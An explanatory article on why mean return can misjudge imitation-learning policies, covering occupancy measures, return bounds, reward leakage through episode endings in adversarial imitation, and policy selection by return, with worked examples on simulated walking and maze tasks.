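# Why mean return can misjudge imitation policies, and how to measure behavioural similarity alongside it

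## What an imitation policy is asked to do, and how return came to score it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of an expert doing a task. It suits tasks where good behaviour is easier to show than to define. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, gives car driving and conversational systems as examples. Researchers most often score the resulting rule for acting, called the imitation policy, by the reward it collects in the task. In the usual setting, the learner never received that reward during training, and a high reward does not by itself show that the policy acts as the expert did.

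### A walking figure and its reward

In Walker2d, for example, a policy controls a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane inside a physics simulator. At every step, the simulator outputs the figure's state, which describes its posture and motion, and the policy maps that state to an action. *MO-Walker2D*, the Farama Foundation's documentation page for the task, lists the state as 17 numbers and the action as six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques on the thigh, leg and foot joints.

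After each action the simulator outputs a reward, a single number. The documentation of Gym, the library through which OpenAI first distributed the task, defines the walker's reward as the sum of three terms: a fixed amount for every step on which the figure stays up, an amount proportional to its forward speed, and a deduction proportional to the sum of the squared action numbers. Under the Farama Foundation's current defaults, the speed term has weight 1, the deduction has weight 0.001, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the figure falls or leans too far. Walking steadily at one metre per second therefore adds about 1,000 points over a full episode. The deduction for effort is at most 6 points over the same episode, even if the gait drives every motor at full torque throughout, because each step's deduction is a thousandth of the sum of six squares, none larger than 1.

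The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Some papers discount it by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. A demonstration is a recording of the expert performing the task, usually as a sequence of states and actions, sometimes of states alone.

To describe a policy's behaviour as a whole, researchers use the occupancy measure, the share of time that the policy spends in each pair of state and action. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

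ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the probability that the policy π picks action a in state s, times the discounted number of visits to s. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns these discounted counts into shares that add to 1. For the walker, the measure includes how often the left knee bends to a given angle while the torso leans forward and the thigh motor runs at half power. The expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where r is the reward, so return compresses the occupancy measure into one number.

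### Ways to learn from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, uses the demonstrations as ordinary training data to predict the action the expert took in a given state. Its weakness, as Ho and Ermon explain, is compounding error. A small mistake puts the walker in a posture that no demonstration contains, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors build up until the walker falls.

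Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that scores the expert's behaviour above the alternatives. It then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes direct copying as learning "how" the expert solves a task, and inverse reinforcement learning as learning "why" the expert behaves that way.

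Adversarial imitation grew out of Ho and Ermon's proof that inverse reinforcement learning with an unrestricted, unpenalised reward function, followed by reinforcement learning, yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. This suggested matching the occupancy measures directly, without first recovering a reward function. In their method, GAIL, a classifier learns to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, while the policy learns to produce pairs that the classifier labels as the expert's. With an ideal classifier and without the optional bonus for randomness, training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not consider GAIL fully a form of inverse reinforcement learning, because it never recovers the expert's reward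 function.

Other methods combine demonstrations with the task's own reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) already assumed a learner that knows its own reward function and also observes a mentor. The later Adroit tasks have a simulated hand hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball. Adroit's creators proposed starting with human demonstrations and then using reinforcement learning, according to *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmark datasets. *D4RL* includes 25 human recordings for each Adroit task, but its "expert" recordings come from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The word "expert" can therefore mean either a person or a policy tuned to the reward.

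In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) hold that optimising a policy on the reward goes against the imitation paradigm. The objection has some force for measurement, because a policy trained on the reward can learn to raise it through behaviour that doesn't serve the reward's intended purpose, which is known as reward hacking.

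### Result, movement and intent

"Imitate the expert" covers three aims, and papers often run them together.

One aim is to achieve the expert's result. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) states the objective as matching expert performance. Because the true reward is unknown, the learner should do well under every reward function in a class that contains the true one. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) also aims for good performance on the true reward rather than an exact match to the expert's policy, and it calls scoring against the true reward "the standard evaluation strategy for imitation learning". For the walker, this aim means covering as much ground as the expert without falling.

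Reproducing the expert's movements is a different aim, and for the walker it means matching stride length, knee angles and rhythm. *To Follow or not to Follow* (2019) aims to mimic a demonstration as closely as possible, with no explicit reward function and from recordings that contain no actions. It also describes how following a demonstration exactly can fail, because the learner may be unable to reach some of the demonstrated states or may differ from the demonstrator in speed or number of joints. Its method therefore selects demonstrated states that the learner can reach and moves the learner to those.

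An imitation policy may also be asked to match the expert's intent, meaning what the demonstrator was trying to do and how, including preferences that the task reward leaves out. Suppose a person steers the walker slowly and keeps its torso level because it stands in for a robot that will carry hot drinks. A policy that covers twice the distance with a lurching torso would earn more reward than the person but spill the drinks. A policy that copies the person's gait, including an accidental stumble, would move very much like the person but reproduce something the person never wanted.

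Nobody observes intent directly. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe the expert's performance measure as unspecified and the reward signal as unobserved. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the reward is unknown, the data do not determine the solution to the learner's problem. Its example is a driver whose performance is an unknown function of car distance.

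Demonstrations, too, are only partial evidence of what the expert intends. Gavenski and colleagues point out that recordings may leave out secondary goals such as safety or fairness if the recorded scenes never called for them, and that a policy learned from an incautious driver will be incautious. Return and similarity are both limited evidence of intent, because whoever wrote the reward may not have fully captured the expert's purposes, and the expert's movements may not fully express them.

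### Mean return and normalised return

Mean return is the average of the return over a number of episodes:

J(policy) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ) / k

where Gⱼ is the return of episode j. Gavenski and colleagues, who call it average episodic reward, report that researchers usually run 10 or 100 episodes and give the standard deviation alongside. A single episode can mislead, since some starting positions lie close to those in the demonstrations and are easier for that reason.

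A mean return of 9,000 means little to a reader who does not know the task. Normalised return, which some papers call "performance", supplies a scale:

P = (J(policy) − J(random)) / (J(expert) − J(random))

A policy scores 0 if its mean return equals that of random actions and 1 if it equals the expert's. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns for HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert. A policy with a mean return of 9,000 therefore scores (9,000 + 280.18) / (12,135 + 280.18), or about 0.75. Benchmarks that multiply the score by 100 would report about 75.

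Normalised return can fall below 0 or exceed 1. *Augmented Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2020) reports a score of 1.56 for behavioural cloning on MountainCar, a task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. Behavioural cloning trains only on agreement with the expert's actions, yet its return exceeded the expert's by more than half the gap between random play and the expert. Gavenski and colleagues take scores above 1 as a sign that the demonstrations may not have been ideal and that the policy may not have learned the teacher's exact behaviour. The score alone is not enough to determine how far each explanation applies.

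A policy's score also depends on how good its expert was. In an example from the same survey, the optimal return is 100 and a random policy earns 0. A policy that earns 75 scores 1 if its expert also earned 75, but 0.75 if its expert earned 100.

### Why researchers adopted return

Return is a natural score in a simulator, as Ho and Ermon's experiments show. Each of their nine control tasks came with a true cost function, which is a reward with its sign reversed. They trained the experts on that cost with reinforcement learning, recorded demonstrations, and withheld the cost from the imitation learners. They then used it to score the learners on the scale from random to expert. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. Behavioural cloning never passed 60% on Humanoid, a three-dimensional walking figure, and two older methods did consistently worse than random actions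 on the four-legged Ant. GAIL was trained to bring its occupancy measure close to the expert's, but the main comparison between methods used return.

Return is a fair test of intent in that design, because the researchers trained the expert only on the reward. A human demonstrator may have other aims. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on synthetic and human demonstrations and concluded that synthetic demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones. Algorithms that researchers evaluate only on synthetic data may perform badly on human data. The finding concerns the choice of algorithm, not the choice of score, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying results from experts trained on the reward to human demonstrators.

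Return is also easy to measure in a simulator, where a few more runs give an accurate mean without human judges. Fu and colleagues, whose benchmark serves the neighbouring field of offline reinforcement learning, evaluate in simulators because testing a policy on a real system means collecting new data, which is hard to standardise, and estimating its value from old recordings is not yet reliable. In a 2017 competition on placing advertisements, such estimates had so much variance that nobody could statistically distinguish the top entries from the baseline, despite an unusually large dataset. Distance measures, by contrast, commonly need access to the teacher, as Gavenski and colleagues note.

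The last attraction of return is that it helps readers compare results across papers. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), an imitation paper, still reports normalised return, on the ground that it allows direct comparison across tasks and datasets. Monteiro and colleagues had warned that such scores are not comparable between environments, because each environment has its own minimum and maximum. The warning seems right for comparisons between tasks. A policy that scores 0.75 has closed three quarters of the gap between the reference values, but the missing quarter may be a slight loss of speed in one task and frequent falls in another. Two papers' scores are directly comparable when the task and reference values are the same.

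People turn to imitation learning when they cannot write down a good reward, but researchers test it largely on tasks that already have one.

### How common the practice is, and how close is close enough

Gavenski and colleagues counted 50 different metrics in the imitation literature and sorted them into three groups. Behaviour metrics indicate how far an agent is from its teacher, domain metrics cover properties of a particular field, such as traffic infractions in driving, and model metrics describe the learning itself, such as accuracy in predicting actions. Behaviour metrics are the most common group, and reward-based metrics are the most used within it, ahead of distances. The survey records 109 uses of quantitative metrics, a figure that includes distances and accuracies as well as return. It records 10 uses of qualitative metrics, such as questionnaires or tests in which people guess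 whether a video shows a human or an agent. Six of the 66 test environments, including the walker, account for more than 80% of all environment uses.

This classification puts return and distance under the same heading, which reflects how researchers use them but obscures the difference between matching the expert's result and matching the expert's movements. In the survey's example of a conflict between the two, a distance over whole trajectories can favour an agent that follows the teacher's path but stops just short of the goal over one that reaches the goal by another route. The survey describes the ultimate goal of imitation learning as accomplishing the task with the help of the teacher's data, not simply copying the teacher's actions. Theoretical work does not always take this view. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the quality of imitation can be measured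 in different ways, and one of its metrics is a divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis lean towards defining imitation by behaviour. They write that the main objective is to replicate what the expert does, not to discover superior strategies, though they include methods that try to improve on a weak expert. They set no single standard for how closely a policy must match the expert. Some tasks require the precise trajectory, while others allow a different path to a similar end result. The choice of standard determines what the algorithm should optimise and how much deviation is acceptable. A walker that outruns its demonstrator scores above 1 on return under either standard, but it is a good imitation only if a similar end result is enough.

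## Why close imitation guarantees similar return, but similar return does not guarantee imitation

A policy's expected return depends only on the reward function and the policy's occupancy measure, which describes how often it visits each state-action pair. Two policies with similar occupancy measures therefore have similar expected returns under the same reward function. But policies with different occupancy measures can also have the same expected return, so similar returns don't show that one policy imitates the other.

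### From occupancy to return

Let ρ(s, a) now stand for shares that add to 1, rather than for Ho and Ermon's discounted counts. The mean reward per step is then the reward of each pair weighted by its share:

mean reward per step = Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a)

Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, uses this identity for a policy's long-run average in tasks without discounting. For discounted return, the same sum is divided by 1 − γ:

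J(policy) = Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective planning horizon. When γ = 0.99, this horizon is 100, so a policy that averages 1 point per step has an expected discounted return of 100.

Subtracting the policy's return from the expert's gives

J(expert) − J(policy) = Σ [ρ_expert(s, a) − ρ_policy(s, a)] · r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

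Both sets of shares add to 1, so the differences in square brackets add to 0. Subtracting the same constant from every reward therefore leaves the sum unchanged. Take the constant halfway between the lowest reward, r_min, and the highest, r_max. No shifted reward is then larger in size than (r_max − r_min)/2. The absolute differences between the shares add up to twice the total variation distance (TV), which is by definition half that sum. Multiplying the two gives the bound:

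|J(expert) − J(policy)| ≤ (r_max − r_min) · TV(ρ_expert, ρ_policy) / (1 − γ)

The total variation distance between two occupancy measures is the share of steps that would have to move to other state-action pairs to turn one measure into the other. Moving a step changes its reward by at most r_max − r_min, and the bound is the sum of these maximum changes.

Xu and colleagues prove the result with 2R_max in place of r_max − r_min, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The two versions agree if rewards run from −R_max to R_max. If the lowest reward is 0, their bound is twice as large. Ciosek's bound, for rewards between 0 and 1, is also twice as large as it needs to be.

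### Close in occupancy, not only in actions

The guarantee requires the occupancy measures to be close. Behavioural cloning trains for a weaker condition, agreement with the expert's actions in the states the expert visits. Xu and colleagues show that the occupancy distance can be as large as the average disagreement over actions times 1/(1 − γ).

In one example, the agent makes a single decision, at the start. One action leads to a state that earns 1 point on every later step, and the other leads to a state that loses 1 point per step. The expert picks the good action with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.85. With γ = 0.99, the expert's expected return is 79.2 and the imitator's is 69.3. The starting state makes up only 1% of discounted time, so the average disagreement over actions is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The occupancy distance is 100 times larger, at 0.05, because the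 first action determines the agent's state for the rest of the episode. The bound on the gap in return is therefore 2 × 0.05 × 100 = 10, and the actual gap is 9.9.

At the same discount, an average disagreement of 0.01 would permit an occupancy distance of 1, which guarantees nothing. This is why the worst-case loss of return in behavioural cloning grows with the square of the effective horizon. For GAIL, which tries to match occupancy measures directly, the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. Xu and colleagues add that this does not make GAIL the better method overall, and their result assumes that GAIL's training reaches a small divergence.

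### Walking, hopping and falling

Suppose a simulated figure earns 1 point per time step for walking, 1.2 for hopping and 0 for lying on the ground after a fall. The expert always walks. Policy A walks for 90% of its time steps and lies on the ground for 10%. Policy B always hops.

Policy A averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 points per step. Its shares differ from the expert's by 0.1 for walking and 0.1 for falling, so its distance, which is half the sum of these differences, is 0.1. Policy B averages 1.2 points per step but has no behaviour in common with the expert, so its distance is 1, the maximum. If a random policy falls at once and earns nothing, normalised return is 0.9 for A and 1.2 for B.

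| | Mean reward per step | Normalised return | Distance from expert | Gap in reward | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (always walks) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A (90% walk, 10% fall) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Policy B (always hops) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The bound holds for both policies but is informative only for A, whose distance of 0.1 is enough to show that its mean reward lies within 0.12 of the expert's. It does not narrow the possibilities for B, because no policy in this task can differ from the expert by more than 1 point per step. However a learner comes to hop, a table of normalised returns produces a rank reversal by placing B above both A and the expert, even though A does exactly what the expert does nine tenths of the time.

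The bound also gives a minimum for the distance, which is the gap in mean reward divided by r_max − r_min. B's surplus of 0.2 implies a distance of at least 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, even if nobody has observed its behaviour. A score above 1 proves that a policy differs from the expert, just as a score below 1 does, provided that the figures are true expectations and not the luck of a few episodes. B's actual distance is six times this minimum.

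### Many ways to earn the same return

A difference in return can reveal that a policy is not a copy of the expert, but a policy can also match the expert's return while behaving differently. A policy that walks for 40% of its steps, hops for 50% and lies on the ground for 10% averages 0.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 1 point, the same as the expert, at a distance of 0.6. A policy that hops for five sixths of its steps and lies on the ground for one sixth also averages 1 point, at a distance of 1. Mixing this second policy with the expert in different proportions gives every distance from 0 to 1 at the same mean reward.

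The three behaviours are also broad categories. A limp and an even stride may both count as walking, although a real occupancy measure has a separate entry for each combination of posture, speed and motor command. If both gaits earn the same reward per step, a policy can replace one with the other without changing its return.

In CartPole, a standard test task, policies that behave differently can easily earn the same return. A cart moves sideways to keep a pole from toppling and earns one point for every step the pole stays up. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2023) tested five imitation methods on this task. Three of them scored 500 points with a standard deviation of 0, as did the expert. These scores show that the pole stayed up but not how the cart moved, since a cart that sways from side to side would earn the same 500 points as one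 that barely moves.

Evaluating under more rewards would separate such policies. For any policy, we can define a reward that is 1 for every state-action pair where the expert spends more time than the policy, and 0 for every other pair. The gap between their mean rewards then equals the total variation distance between their occupancy measures. For policy B, this reward is 1 only for walking, so the expert averages 1 and B averages 0. Ciosek uses this relation to connect two definitions of imitation. If a policy's mean reward is close to the expert's under every reward between 0 and 1, its occupancy measure is also close to the expert's, and the reverse holds up to a constant factor. Ordinary evaluation is a much weaker test because it computes return under only one reward.

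### A maze with two routes

The expert and the hopper in the walking example had different returns, but Monteiro and colleagues describe a case in which return may not differ. A maze has two routes of equal length, and the floor on one of them has a slight chance of breaking. A cautious policy never takes the risky route, while a bold policy ignores the risk. A student trained on the cautious policy's demonstrations might learn to avoid the weak floor, or it might end up closer to the bold policy, and normalised return may not distinguish between these outcomes.

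This can happen in two ways. Suppose each route takes ten steps and each step loses 1 point, so an uneventful episode returns −10. If the reward has no penalty for a broken floor and the policy can still reach the exit in ten steps, the two policies have identical expected returns, and no number of test episodes would distinguish them by return.

If a break now subtracts a further 40 points and happens once in 1,000 crossings, the bold policy's expected return is −10.04, against −10 for the cautious one. The reward includes the danger, but a test of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no break, in which case both policies score −10. If the routes separate at the first step, the two policies share no state-action pairs in either version, so the distance between them is 1.

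Monteiro and colleagues conclude that similar returns do not demonstrate imitation if the trajectories are radically different. For their own method, they therefore also reported how accurately a trained classifier could tell the student's sequences of states from the teacher's. Its accuracy was between 49% and 51% in all four tasks, about the same as guessing.

The one-way bound can reveal differences that this check misses. In LunarLander, where a craft has to land on a fixed spot, the classifier did no better than chance, but the student policy's normalised return was only 0.81. Identical behaviour would have earned an identical return, so the student must have differed from the teacher in the states it visited or the actions it took. The classifier received only states, and firing an engine lowers the return, so part of the difference may lie in the actions. The classifier may also have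 been too weak to detect a difference in the states.

Another result from the same experiments may be a real example of rank reversal. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing up to a given height, an older method averaged a return of −75.65 and the new one −78.84. Monteiro and colleagues attribute the difference to a reward that favours hectic movement, whereas their classifier pushed the new method towards more consistent trajectories. This explanation remains a conjecture, because they gave no similarity figure for the older method and its return had a standard deviation of 12.85.

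### What an average over episodes hides

The weak floor also shows how averaging loses information. In the version with a penalty, the two policies' mean returns differ by only 0.04 points, but the bold policy's worst episodes return −50, while the cautious policy never returns less than −10. A common measure of these worst cases is conditional value at risk, the mean return over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. For the worst thousandth, it is −50 for the bold policy and −10 for the cautious one.

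Actual imitation learners have shown this pattern. *RAIL* (Santara, 2017) found that GAIL's episode costs had heavier tails than the expert's on several simulated control tasks, making catastrophic failures more likely. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) argues that an imitator trained without regard to risk may do worse than the expert on measures of risk.

An imitator can match the expert's occupancy measure perfectly and still have a different distribution of returns. Suppose an episode has two steps, and at each the expert either strides, earning 1, or pauses, earning 0. The expert tosses a coin to choose its first action and repeats that action at the second step, so its return is 0 or 2, equally often. An imitator tosses a new coin at each step. At each step it strides as often as the expert does, so it has the same occupancy measure and the same mean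 return of 1. But half of its episodes return 1, which the expert's episodes never do.

This can happen because the expert's second choice depends on its first, and the state does not record that choice. Most imitation methods train Markovian policies, which choose actions based only on the current state. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) points out that such policies can match any expert's occupancy measure, and hence its mean return under every reward, but not always its attitude to risk. The paper proposes matching the expert's whole distribution of returns. It measures the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which episodes' returns would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. In the coin example, a quarter of all episodes would have to move up by one point and another quarter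 down by one point, so the distance is 0.5.

Lazzati and Metelli's remedy is to make the policy also depend on the reward it has collected so far. In the coin example, an imitator that has earned 1 point strides again and an imitator that has earned nothing pauses again, which reproduces the expert's returns exactly. They prove that some policy of this type always matches the expert's distribution of returns. To keep the policy small enough to store, they round the collected reward to a grid, which introduces a small error.

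A further experiment used 50 small random problems, each with two states, two actions and five steps, and experts whose choices depended on the past. With 10,000 demonstrations, the average Wasserstein distance between behavioural cloning's returns and the expert's was 0.068, almost the same as with 1,000. A version of cloning that also tracked collected reward reached 0.005. When the experts were Markovian, plain cloning did slightly better than this version, at 0.003 against 0.004.

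The effect depends on the expert's memory, so it matters more for human demonstrators than for experts that are Markovian policies. It was also modest in these problems relative to the possible range of returns, 0 to 5, though longer episodes widened the difference. Lazzati and Metelli worked only with small tables of states and actions, used no real-world data and mostly assumed the expert's reward was known.

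Two policies can have the same distribution of returns and still move differently, because the distribution shows how often each total occurs but not which movements produced it. If the walker's two legs are identical, for example, a gait that drags the left leg and its mirror image, which drags the right, reach the same speeds with the same effort. They therefore have the same distribution of returns, although an observer could easily tell them apart.

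Lazzati and Metelli also state the stricter aim of matching the distribution of returns under every possible reward. A policy that achieves this also matches the mean return under every reward, so by Ciosek's result its occupancy measure is close to the expert's. They prove that a manageable number of demonstrations contain enough information for this if the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, but they offer no practical algorithm. The trajectory-level divergences in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* can be computed without a reward. That analysis treats recovering the expert's reward as a separate question with its own error measure.

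### When return is enough

A high return does guarantee imitation if only the expert's behaviour can earn it. If the rewards in the walking example were 1 for walking, 0.8 for hopping and 0 for falling, any step not spent walking would earn at least 0.2 points less than walking. A policy that averages 0.98 per step would then be at a distance of at most 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 from the expert.

Ciosek defines a reward that is 1 for each state-action pair that occurs in the demonstrations and 0 for all others. If the expert never randomises, and under some technical conditions, a policy that maximises this reward comes close to the expert in total variation distance once there are enough demonstrations. The method does not work for experts that randomise, because every fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomises.

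Task rewards seldom have this property, and an evaluator may not want an exact copy of the expert. In that case, return is sufficient if the reward measures everything the evaluator cares about. If the reward measures only ground covered, an evaluator who wants nothing else should prefer policy B to the expert, but one who wants the figure to carry hot drinks should not, because the reward doesn't account for spilling.

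In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some policy beats another on the first reward but loses to it on the second. The walking example fits this definition. The expert always walks, so ranking policies by how closely they match it is the same as ranking them by a reward of 1 for walking and 0 for anything else. This reward and the task's own reward rank policies A and B in opposite orders.

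Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including randomised ones, such reversals are absent only when the two rewards rank all policies identically or one reward ranks them all as equal. This is because return is a sum of visit counts weighted by reward. Unless the two rewards favour the same changes in behaviour, some change raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

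With fewer candidate policies, an incomplete reward can be harmless. In an example from the same work, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse combination strictly above a better one. But a reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. An incomplete reward misranks combinations like this when the omitted items can together outweigh an item it includes.

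*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats this definition as the standard one but calls it particularly strict, and applies it to a set of just two policies. Because the definition is strict, the theorem shows only that a reversal exists somewhere among all policies, not that one is likely among the few policies in a published comparison.

An evaluator may also care about the spread of outcomes. Someone who would accept a lower average speed in exchange for fewer falls needs more than mean return, even if the reward scores every step correctly. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some orderings of policies cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Even when a reward could include a concern, measuring it separately may be more useful. Gavenski and colleagues note that keeping driving measures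 such as time to collision separate from the reward makes the policy's behaviour easier to understand.

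## How exploitation of reward enters a policy meant to imitate

A policy trained purely by imitation never receives the task's reward, but information about that reward can still reach it through the way episodes end, or through researchers who train many policies and keep the one with the highest return. Either route could lead the figure in the walking example to hop, although nothing in the expert's demonstrations would teach it to. Some methods also add the task reward to the training objective. In adversarial imitation, the policy may also exploit the classifier, whose output serves as a reward.

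### Leakage through the end of an episode

GAIL's classifier, usually called the discriminator, outputs a number D(s, a) between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The policy then learns by trial and error from a reward computed from D. Two formulas are common:

reward = −log(1 − D)

reward = log D

Both −log(1 − D) and log D increase with D, so both give higher rewards to pairs that resemble the expert's, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this difference in sign can determine what the policy learns. The usual implementations assign a reward of 0 to everything after an episode ends, so the policy can increase its return by prolonging the episode under the positive formula, or by ending it sooner under the negative one.

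Suppose the discriminator for the walker has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every pair. The reward −log(1 − D), using natural logarithms, is then 0.69 per step. At γ = 0.99, a walker that falls after 20 steps receives a total discounted reward of 12.6, and one that stays up indefinitely receives 69.3. The policy learns to stay up, although its reward contains no information about the expert. If the reward is log D instead, the totals are −12.6 and −69.3, and the best policy is to fall as soon as possible.

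Training the discriminator does not necessarily remove the bias. Suppose it outputs 0.5 for movements that match the expert's and 0.1 for a shuffle that rarely appears in the demonstrations. With a reward of −log(1 − D) and a discount factor of 0.99, ten steps of perfect imitation followed by a fall earn 6.6, while endless shuffling earns 10.5.

This is a case of reward leakage, in which information about the task reward reaches the learner through the design of the environment. The walker's task reward includes a bonus for staying up, which is reflected in the length of its episodes, and an imitation reward that is always positive gives the learner a higher total for longer episodes. Ho and Ermon's result on matching occupancy measures does not prevent this, because their occupancy measure counts visits over unlimited time, whereas these implementations drop every step after the episode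 ends.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested an untrained discriminator on Hopper, a simulated one-legged figure whose task reward also includes a survival bonus. With the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations, the policy reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. It beat behavioural cloning, although the experimenters had made cloning harder by keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration. On a task like this, a moderate return is not evidence that a policy has learned anything from the expert.

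A bonus for survival does harm when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and on to the goal. A looping policy goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and only then to the goal. The step from start to middle makes up half of each policy's steps, so an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for it. The final step makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the looping policy's, which gives 2/3. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations and gets 0. The corresponding rewards are 0.693, 1.099 and 0, and the discounted totals at γ = 0.99 are

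expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

looping policy: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The loop earns more than the expert's route, even though it includes a step the expert never takes. With these rewards, the expert's route would earn more only if γ were below about 0.73, and this threshold differs from task to task.

The same failure appeared with human demonstrations. People wearing virtual-reality headsets steered a simulated robot arm to reach a block or push one block next to another. The learner, given 600 demonstrations and the reward −log(1 − D), failed completely until Kostrikov and colleagues corrected how it handled episode endings.

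A reward formula that can take either sign can also be exploited. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) uses log D − log(1 − D). Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the new policy, so D is small and the reward is negative (−2.2 per step at D = 0.1). The learner then tends to end episodes early because this avoids further negative reward.

The software may leak more than the length of an episode. According to *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (Dsouza, 2022), Gym also reports whether an episode ended because time ran out, and its robotics tasks report whether the agent succeeded. To test how much a learner can do without an expert, Dsouza removed the part of GAIL's training objective that uses demonstrations. The remaining network gave every image the same negative reward. Policies trained on it still learned to reach the goal in several mazes, while ordinary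 GAIL, which uses demonstrations, failed. In a maze with lava, the modified method failed too. Reaching either the lava or the goal ends the episode, so an incentive to finish quickly does not favour the goal.

These results come from a personal blog and three training runs per task. Several other constant rewards that Dsouza tried did not work, although in theory they should have. The experiments show that leakage can be enough to learn a task, but they don't measure how much of a typical published return comes from leakage.

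### Closing the leak

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to let the discriminator judge what happens after the end as well. An episode that ends passes into an absorbing state, which then repeats for ever. An extra entry in the state vector marks it: this entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The discriminator sees absorbing states in both the demonstrations and the policy's own episodes, and learns a reward for them as it does for any other state. The return from the last step T becomes

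R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(absorbing) / (1 − γ)

The untrained discriminator also gives the absorbing state a reward of 0.69 per step, so a figure that falls receives the same total, 69.3, as one that stays up, and the preference for survival disappears. After training, the reward depends on where the expert spends its time. If the expert is a walker that never falls, it never enters the absorbing state, so a policy receives little reward after a fall. If the expert reaches a goal quickly and spends most of its time there, a policy that loops on the way loses reward.

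The correction has drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that it turns a finite-length task into an infinite one and requires extra software around each environment. Dsouza adds that the marker may be hard to implement when the observations are images. Kostrikov and colleagues tried computing the infinite sum directly from the formula, but training was much less stable than when the learner stepped through the absorbing states.

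Another solution is to give every episode the same length. The seals project, a collection of modified Gym tasks, does this by never ending an episode early, so a walker that falls stays in the simulation until time runs out. Episode length then carries no information about success. Dsouza points out that it is still unclear what a policy should do for the rest of the episode once it has reached its goal.

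### Selecting policies by their return

Even without leakage, the task reward can affect the result after training. Researchers commonly try many hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each learning step, and save versions of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. They then keep the policy with the highest return. This selection uses the reward even if every candidate learned only from demonstrations.

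Suppose three training runs for the walking figure happen to produce policies that hop for 0%, 10% and 30% of their steps and otherwise walk. Their mean rewards are 1.00, 1.02 and 1.06, and their distances from the expert, who always walks, are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. A researcher who selects by return will keep and publish the policy that resembles the expert least.

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, studied this practice by training more than 10,000 agents on nine tasks, five from Gym and four from Adroit. They used behavioural cloning, a version of GAIL and a third method that minimises a distance between the policy's and the expert's state-action distributions. For each method and task, they trained 100 combinations of settings with five random seeds each and evaluated every policy 20 times during training. They then simulated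 researchers who each try 25 combinations and keep the best policy, with or without the option of choosing an earlier checkpoint.

When the simulated researchers selected policies by return and could choose earlier checkpoints, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. In Adroit's pen task, behavioural cloning did significantly better than the expert. Hussenot and colleagues argue that methods meant to mimic the expert should not outperform it, and they attribute the result to how the policies were selected.

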